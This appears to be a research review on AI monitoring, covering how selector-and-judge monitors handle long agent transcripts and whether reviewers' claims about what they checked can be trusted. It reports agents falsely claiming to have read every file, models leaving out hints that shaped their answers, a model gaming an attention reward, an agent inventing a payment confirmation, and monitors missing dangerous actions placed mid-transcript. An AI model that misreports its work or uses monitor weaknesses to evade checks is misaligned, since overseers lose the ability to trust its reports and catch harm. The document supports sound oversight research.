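The main reason to divide the reading is that monitors do worse on long transcripts. A coding agent's transcript often exceeds 500,000 tokens, while the benchmarks for monitors rarely go beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity to the start of transcripts in which an agent does something subtly dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 then missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

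The position of the action also mattered, and detection was worst when the action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without first reasoning caught only 5% of the cases.

Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts so that each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure that rate precisely. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a higher threshold for flagging rather than a weaker ability to tell bad transcripts from clean ones.

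Prompting restored part of the lost performance. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for dangerous actions helped it catch obvious ones, but not subtle ones with 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. More reasoning usually helped too, as did running the monitor at several points during the agent's work, so it could read the dangerous action while that action was still near the end of the text.

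A reviewer can also be given too little text. *StepShield* (2026) varied how many earlier steps a language model saw when it judged an agent's current step. The model's detection rate was 58% with the current step alone, 62% with the five steps before it and 60% with the whole history. These differences are small, and the runs were no longer than 20 steps.

### Extracting quotations

A two-stage review works as follows:

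1. A first model, the selector, reads the whole transcript and copies out passages or writes down facts.
2. A program passes this material to a second model, the judge, usually along with the task that the agent was supposed to do.
3. The judge gives a suspicion score without ever seeing the transcript.
4. The developer sets a threshold, and people look at whatever scores above it.

In 2025, the research group Aether tested a version of this approach that it calls extract-and-evaluate monitoring. Models wrote short Python programs, and some also had a hidden side task, such as making the program at least twice as long as necessary. The selector, GPT-4.1-mini, had to quote at least five passages from each model's reasoning, whether or not it found anything suspicious. A judge then scored the quotes from 0 to 100.

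The baselines were three monitors from earlier work, all built on GPT-4.1-mini. One read only the finished program, one read the program and the reasoning, and the third averaged their scores. Aether set every threshold so that 1% of transcripts without a side task raised an alarm. A side task counted as subtle if the monitor that read only the program caught it less than half the time.

| Selector and judge | Gain over the best baseline, all side tasks | Gain, subtle side tasks |
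|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 points | 18.2 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 | 27.3 points | 38.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | 27.8 points |

A lower criterion cannot explain these gains, because false alarms stayed at 1%. In the first row, the improvement came from judging the same evidence again without the surrounding text, not from better reading by the selector. Aether reused the output of the baseline monitor that had read the program and the reasoning, so the selected passages were exactly the ones that baseline had found. The baseline had often quoted an incriminating passage but still given the transcript a low score.

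But the judge also had different instructions, which told it to look for deviations from the coding problem and explained what the scores should mean. The baseline monitor still did far worse when Aether added some of these changes to its instructions. Asking it for quotes before the score made little difference. Removing the other text is therefore the most likely cause of the gain, but nobody gave the full transcript to a monitor with exactly the judge's instructions. The larger gain with GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret because no baseline used that stronger model to read whole transcripts.

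These transcripts were also short. The models averaged about 3,500 to 7,800 tokens per problem, so extraction helped even where length was hardly an obstacle. Aether expects longer agent runs to be harder, because a judge that lacks context may find harmless behaviour suspicious.

### Writing a ledger of facts

For longer transcripts, *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, ICLR workshop, 2026) had the first model write a ledger, a structured list of facts, such as who received each payment and how much, with no opinion about whether anything is wrong. The second model reads only the ledger and scores it from 1 to 5.

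The transcripts show an agent reading a user's emails and paying the user's debts. The researchers padded them with irrelevant searches to reach as many as 50,000 tokens or more, and planted one of four violations:

- a payment to an address one letter away from the right one
- a payment to the wrong person
- a large prohibited payment split into several small ones
- a payment from money set aside for something else

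One measure was the average score of transcripts with a violation minus the average score of matching transcripts without one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read everything at once, this gap fell to about zero in the longest transcripts. Beyond 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors sometimes scored the harmless transcripts higher than those with violations. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation.

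The comparison favours the ledger in several ways. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what sort of fact the first model should collect, but gave the baseline only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour. That instruction also included the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious", which could lead a monitor to disregard some of the planted violations. Some baseline monitors also refused to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused at least 80% of the split-payment cases at every length, apparently because it classified them as requests for help with money laundering. In addition, a difference in average scores does not show what share of violations each monitor would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

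Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, removed the first of these advantages. A model wrote their ledgers without any information about which rules would be checked later. The same 12-billion-parameter model then checked each rule, either from the ledger or from the whole transcript. The ledger gave a reliably higher AUC on four of the eight sets of rules and no reliable difference on the other four.

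One set contained rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% or less, the model caught 60% of these violations from the ledger and 6% from the full transcript. A 31-billion-parameter model caught 45% from the full transcript.

The researchers also gave the model both the ledger and the full record of the agent's actions. This resembles an ordinary hint, because the model has the selected facts along with everything else.

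| AUC of the 12-billion-parameter model | Ledger only | Full action record only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that combine facts, office tasks | 0.777 | 0.678 | 0.691 |
| Reworded rules about one action, customer service | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.789 |
| Rules about one action, office tasks | 0.889 | 0.862 | 0.886 |
| Sabotage while operating a computer | 0.770 | 0.865 | 0.878 |

In the first two rows, the model did worse when it had the extra text along with the ledger. For this model, removing the other text gave a benefit that pointing at the important facts did not. In the last row, the model did better with the full record, which included evidence from long file contents and command outputs that the ledger had left out.

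In a third arrangement, the model read the full transcript but first had to list the actions relevant to the rule. Its accuracy then no longer differed reliably from the ledger reader's. Its main remaining disadvantage was token use, at 30,000 tokens per check on the office tasks against about 2,100 for the ledger. Writing the ledger also takes many tokens, so it saves tokens only from the second rule onwards.

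Stronger monitors may need less of this help. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five ways of monitoring, using five models. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 when the judge saw two debaters' arguments instead of the transcript, whereas GPT-5 needed only to read the transcript directly.

### The selection ceiling

Suppose a selector passes on 85% of faults and the judge detects 90% of the faults it receives. Together they detect:

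0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%

Of 100 faults, 15 never reach the judge and the judge misses another 8.5, so 76.5% are found. A perfect judge would raise the total only to 85%. Dividing the work is better than having a single reader check the whole text only if that reader would find fewer than 76.5% of the faults at the same rate of false alarms. That may well be true for a very long transcript, but on a short one a good monitor might find 90% by itself.

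A selector that flags more text raises the maximum share of faults the pair can catch, but it also gives the judge more to read. If the selector passes on 95% of the faults, the judge has to detect at least 80.5% of those for the pair to do as well as before.

The 90% has to refer to the faults that the selector passes on. If developers instead test the judge separately, by giving it every fault directly, and it detects 90%, the combined rate could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. It would be 85% if the ten faults that the judge misses are all among the 15 that the selector misses, and 75% if none of them are.

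A judge can flag a faulty item without seeing the fault, but only by chance. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in successful agent runs and gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw exactly what it would have seen for the original, clean run. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, and it flagged the clean runs just as often. The detection rate alone made the judge look useful, although it had no information about the faults. When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

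In practice, selectors lose evidence. In Aether's experiment, two of the subtle side tasks remained hard to catch, and the selector's quotes often left out the passages that mentioned them. A better judge could not have helped when those passages were missing. Replacing the selector with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which reasoned at length before choosing quotes, raised the gain on subtle tasks from 18.2 to 27.8 points.

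Nagarajan and colleagues measured the loss more directly. They checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The ledgers recorded that detail together with the action in 71% of cases. A more rigid ledger format did so in only 30%, and in one example it reduced ten purchases to a single line, losing an amount needed to check a spending rule. On rules about what a message said, AUC was 0.127 lower with ledgers than with full transcripts. The researchers recommend keeping the original transcripts because no later check of the ledger can recover a fact it left out.

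### Faults spread over distant passages

Some faults are visible only across several passages. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on agents that handle customers' transactions, separates defects visible within a single turn from those that depend on several turns. A $3,100 payment may be harmless on its own, and only seeing it with two others reveals that the agent got around a limit.

Selection can make such faults harder to detect. Suppose the judge needs to see all three payments, and the selector passes on each one 85% of the time, independently of the others. All three then reach the judge only 61% of the time. If the judge detects 90% of the faults it receives in full, the overall detection rate is 55%. The rate could be even lower if the selector looks for suspicious passages, because no single payment looks suspicious. If the selector tends to pass on either all of the payments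 or none, the rate stays closer to 76.5%.

A ledger avoids part of this problem because it is supposed to record every payment, suspicious or not. It also brings together facts that were tens of thousands of tokens apart. For example, checking the rule against emailing people whom the user had not mentioned requires comparing an action with the user's messages. On that rule, the ledger reader in *Write Once, Check Many* had an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.591 for the same model and 0.630 for the larger model when they read everything. A program that listed each tool call did no better than chance (0.480), because its list left out the user's messages.

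The judge may not understand the facts even when they are brought together. Yang and colleagues found that a ledger's neutral wording sometimes hid the significance of split payments, so the judge gave them lower scores. The larger model reading everything also did better than the ledger reader, by 0.080, on rules that required counting orders or adding up amounts across a customer-service conversation.

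### Cropping an image

With images, the equivalent is to crop and enlarge a region, which the model often chooses itself. In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), a model first proposed a region in a crowded picture and then answered from the crop. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 49.3%.

Cropping matters more when the target is tiny. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions about details in dense scenes such as streets, shelves and maps. In 99% of the questions, the relevant detail took up at most 1% of the picture. The models could request up to 100 crops and kept the full image in view, which is a milder treatment than giving a judge only a few quotes. The researchers also secretly replaced the crops with other images.

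| Correct answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full image, no crops | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| Crops that the model requested | 56.0% | 31.2% |
| Black images instead of the crops | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Random crops | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Random crops that exclude the target | 13.3% | 10.3% |

The models therefore needed the content of the right region, and requesting a crop did not help by itself. People who could zoom in freely reached 63% by majority vote.

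The search logs make it possible to separate selection from judgement. Gemini captured the whole target in a crop in 77.8% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 77.0%. Even if all their correct answers came from these runs, Gemini was right in at most 72% of them and GPT-5.4 in at most 41%. GPT-5.4 first captured the target after about two crops, then requested nearly ten more. Most of its errors therefore came in runs where it had captured the target. Doubao-Seed-1.8 captured the target in only 33.8% of runs and answered correctly in 31.8%, so poor selection was probably its main limit.

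Cropping an image removes the surroundings and enlarges what is left. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects in three small models. They took questions that the models first got wrong but then got right with a sharp, enlarged crop of the correct region, and tried weaker changes on the same questions. The results below come from images that the models had first seen at reduced resolution.

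| Change | Wrong answers corrected, right region | Wrong answers corrected, random region |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out everything outside the region | 23–38% | 9–15% |
| Add a crop at the original size | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| Add an enlarged crop with no new detail | 65–74% | 1–2% |

Enlarging the region helped far more than removing its surroundings. The model had already received everything in the enlarged crop, but enlarging it spread the region over more visual tokens. Quoting part of a transcript has no such benefit, so the gains from cropping are weak evidence of what extraction does for text. The experiment also used regions marked by human annotators. When the models had to find the region themselves in a very coarse image, their boxes covered the target in only 19–62% of cases.

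Some models leave a record of the regions they supposedly inspected by cropping, but the contents of those crops can have almost no effect on their accuracy. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced every requested crop with one from a random part of the same image. On one benchmark, accuracy barely changed for DeepEyes (83.3% to 83.8%) and Thyme (83.2% to 82.2%), but it fell from 91.1% to 30.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, partly because Qwen detected that the crops were wrong and kept requesting new ones until it reached the limit.

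## What a reviewer says about where it looked

A reviewer of flagged code may write, "I checked the flagged section closely." If such statements were reliable, a developer could ask the reviewer how a hint changed what it examined and trust the answer. Human reviewers are a useful first test of that reliability because an eye tracker can check their answers against where they looked.

### People's memory for where they looked

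*You think you know where you looked?* (Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe, 2016) tested how well people could recall their own eye movements in natural and artificial scenes. As *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) summarises the result, people who had looked at a scene for three seconds were no better at marking where they had looked than at guessing where someone else had.

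A follow-up, *Even if I showed you where you looked* (2017), measured this. Seventeen people searched crowded "Where's Waldo" pictures for three seconds at a time. On a third of the trials, they then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had just looked. The researchers drew circles around the real and reported places and calculated how much the circles overlapped. The overlap was 26%, compared with 21% expected by chance and a ceiling of 66%. In half of the trials, a spotlight had followed each person's gaze and dimmed the rest of the picture, showing them where they were looking as they searched. This raised the overlap only to 28%.

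People do better when they only have to recognise their own gaze pattern. Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, found that people could tell their own pattern from random locations or from a pattern recorded on a different image. They were much worse at telling it from another person's pattern on the same image, though still better than chance. In *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*, people could pick out the path their eyes had taken to a target only when the other path came from a search for a different target. So people may know where someone with their goal would probably look, but remember little about where they actually looked.

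A radiologist who reports having checked the left lung may be relying on the same kind of knowledge. But checking a marked spot is a deliberate act, so people may remember it better than individual eye movements, though none of these experiments tested that.

People may forget where they have looked, so Drew and Williams tested whether showing them would help. In six experiments, 109 people searched for a faint coloured shape in a photograph or a mammogram-like texture. In the first three experiments, people could hold down a key to see a red grid over either the squares they had looked at or the ones they hadn't. The grid did not reliably change their accuracy or speed. Some people rarely used the key, so in the fourth experiment every square started out grey and cleared only as the person looked at it. People took much longer and did not find more targets.

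In the last two experiments, people gave an answer, saw which ten of the 24 squares they had looked at the least, and could then change their answer. In the first, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate rose from 66% to 79%. But the ten squares included the target on only about 8% of trials with a target, and people did no better on those trials than on the others. The gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent targets, and they consider it a false positive.

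### Models that use a hint without mentioning it

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this text can leave out what determined the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert or a pattern in the positions of the right answers. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without planted cues.

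Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models admit to using a hint. Young later applied much the same method to 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If it switches to that option, the researchers conclude that it used the hint.
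4. For those cases only, a judge (another language model) reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint's role.

Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

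Young's figures are higher, at 70% overall. They range from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints it used, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a more generous judge. The rates also depend on the kind of hint:

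| What the hint told the model | Answers that switched to the hint | Share that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |

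The last figure is probably too low, because the method counts every switch to the hinted option as influence, and models sometimes switch answers for unrelated reasons. In another of Young's tests, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, 186 answers switched to it. If about as many of the 650 switches in the last row were unrelated to the hint, the models acknowledged roughly half of the hints that actually influenced them.

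The rate depends even more on what counts as an acknowledgement. The judge behind these figures had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which counted phrases such as "the professor believes" as enough, gave a rate of 97% for the professor hint instead of 54%. So the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

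The reader of a review may also see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 88% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

AI reviewers may be especially unlikely to mention a location hint when it is accurate. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 95% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If an AI reviewer behaves the same way, a developer who reads its explanations would underestimate how often an accurate hint led the reviewer to a fault.

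### Claims to have read files

All of these experiments detect influences that go unmentioned. Someone who relies on the sentence "I checked the flagged section closely" has the opposite problem, because the reviewer may not have examined the section it mentions. Either failure can occur without the other, so a reviewer could acknowledge every hint it used and still report checks it never made.

The second failure, in which a reviewer claims to have checked something it didn't, is also harder to test. An experimenter can detect an unmentioned influence by comparing answers with and without the hint, but detecting a false claim of checking requires a record of the examination that doesn't depend on the reviewer's own words. Agents' logs contain such a record.

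In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used these logs to check what agents claimed about their reviews. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. They prompted each agent to report how it had scoped its review. All the files in a task fit within the context window of every commercial model tested, so those models had no technical reason to skip any.

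An agent got credit for reading a file if even one line unique to that file appeared in its tool output. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. A language model then read the review from each of these incomplete runs and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed to have read every file.

| Model | Runs with an unopened file | Of these: admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed to have read everything |
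|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 files of a payments service, "not a sample". It had not opened 46 of them, including one with a planted defect that it missed.

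An agent's claim to have read everything was weak evidence that it had. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if agents had made the claim in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of the claims would have been true, compared with a 32% rate of complete reading across all runs.

This standard is strict, because one unopened file out of 240 makes the claim false. In a later part of the experiment, agents that worked alone opened 87% of the files on average, so a claim to have read one particular file would be true much more often. An agent would presumably also open a flagged file early, but none of these tasks included a flag. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones, so agents may overclaim much less in ordinary reviews.

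The false claims mattered because agents that made them missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their reading did warn the reader, but they missed the most defects, at 77%. This was partly because many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to detect.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work would help. In 1,200 further runs, they either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that each take on part of the task. Requiring subagents raised the share of files opened from 87% to 97% and the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled the reader, by a false claim or by silence, rose from 81% to 94%.

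One possible cause is that training rewards reports that look complete. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims full coverage to one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI had earlier reduced false claims by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

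Agents make other false claims about their actions. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking a trip reported a payment confirmation message that had never appeared. It then created calendar events from reservation details it had never seen.

The agent's tools can also contribute to overclaiming. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared tool outputs with and without relevant disclosures. Agents overclaimed much less with the disclosures in all but one group of tests. Models that judged the agents' answers also reversed most of their verdicts once they saw the fuller output. A second reviewer who relies on the same incomplete output can therefore approve the same false claim.

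### What a written review can reveal

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) argues that nobody can reliably tell from an agent's words alone whether it followed a procedure. Shin told agents to open each file individually, without scripts or delegation. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then processed the files in a batch. None of the six models tested complied under the default instructions. When Shin removed the tools that made delegation possible, compliance rose to 75%. Nine people who read only the agents' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied.

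An agent that reads files in a batch after promising not to may still have examined them. These results are therefore better for judging agents' claims about how they read files than their claims to have examined them.

A reviewer that correctly names a specific defect has almost certainly read the relevant code. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool output, and only 2% of the time otherwise. A correct finding is therefore better evidence of where a reviewer looked than the statement "I read every file", which it could make without reading them.

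A hint can weaken this evidence. If the flag on line 212 also describes the suspected problem, the reviewer can repeat the description without examining the line. If the hint gives only the location, the reviewer has to find out what is wrong there. An experimenter could also ask the reviewer about a detail that the hint did not reveal, such as which variable the faulty line changes.

A reviewer that has the right text in front of it may still not have checked it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof by itself and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, in effect describing the standard argument instead of the one in the file.

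The same reports stated that the model had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification. The faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification, so a reader with no mathematical training could have seen that the second claim was false. Smyth and colleagues offer the interpretation that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory, but they do not report how often this happened.

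This is the closest evidence to the case of a flagged passage. The model had only one proof to read, so it could not have overlooked it among other files, yet it described a check that its own report contradicted. A log of opened files would not have revealed the problem. This failure also differs from one in which a hint changes the reviewer's verdict without the reviewer finding the flaw, because here the model described the text itself inaccurately.

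### Training a model to attend to what it mentions

Another approach is to train a model so that its words and its attention agree. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, in a method they call Self-Saliency. As the model reasons about a picture during training, another program finds the objects that each sentence mentions and draws boxes around them. The model then earns a reward based on this score:

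score = average attention to a patch inside the boxes / highest attention to any patch in the picture

If the patches inside the boxes receive an average weight of 0.02 and the highest weight anywhere is 0.05, the score is 0.4. The researchers measured attention in only two heads, both in layer 22, because scores in these heads were most closely related to correct answers. Layer 22 is within the range where Gandikota and Bau found most of their gaze heads. The model also earned rewards for correct answers and for following the required format.

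The attention reward helped slightly. The average score across 25 benchmarks was 64.3, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the reward. Rewarding attention to a fixed rectangle in the middle of each picture, or to the objects named in the question, gave no improvement over using no attention reward.

A model can increase its reward by attending more to what it mentions, or by mentioning what it already attends to. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over a picture. If it describes a cup that fills 5% of the picture, 5% of its attention is on the object it describes. If it describes a table that fills 40%, 40% is. Describing the table instead of the cup increases the reward, even though the model's attention hasn't changed.

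Berger and colleagues separated the two effects by holding the text fixed. They took 100 examples not used for training and collected the reasoning that the model wrote for each one before and after the attention training, which gave 200 texts. They then used teacher forcing, feeding all 200 texts to both versions of the model word by word, as if each version had written them itself. Both versions processed the same words about the same objects, so any difference in attention had to come from the training.

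| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the model's own reasoning | 230 | 150 |
| Attention inside the boxes, fixed text, two rewarded heads | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| Attention inside the boxes, fixed text, all heads in layer 22 | 0.612 | 0.621 |

The model mainly changed what it wrote. Its reasoning became about a third shorter, and its sentences referred to larger regions. With the text held fixed, the two rewarded heads gave the mentioned regions exactly the same share of their attention as before. The average share across the whole layer rose by just under one percentage point, a small but statistically reliable increase.

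The model may also have raised its score without changing its words or its attention to the objects. Vision-language models pay disproportionate attention to the edges of a picture, and the most attended patch is usually in a corner. After training, the two rewarded heads attended less to the corners and more to the rest of the border. If the highest weight falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the score in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the objects receive no more attention. When Berger and colleagues divided by the average attention instead of the highest, the model no longer did better than one trained without the attention reward.

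If a code reviewer responded to such training in the same way, it might stop claiming to have checked sections it had barely attended to. Its reports would then be better evidence of what it examined, to the extent that attention weights are good evidence of that. But the training would not have made the reviewer check the flagged section.
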